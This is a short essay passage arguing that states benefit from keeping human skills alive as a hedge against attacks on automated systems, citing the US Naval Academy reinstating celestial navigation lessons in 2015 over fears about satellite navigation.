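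States have a reason to pay to keep people's skills up that doesn't fade in the same way. An enemy can attack an automated system even if it rarely fails in ordinary use, and gains more from the attack if nobody can work without the system. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars, but brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because the Navy feared attacks on satellite navigation. No treaty required the change, and the Navy didn't need to know whether its rivals were teaching the same skill.
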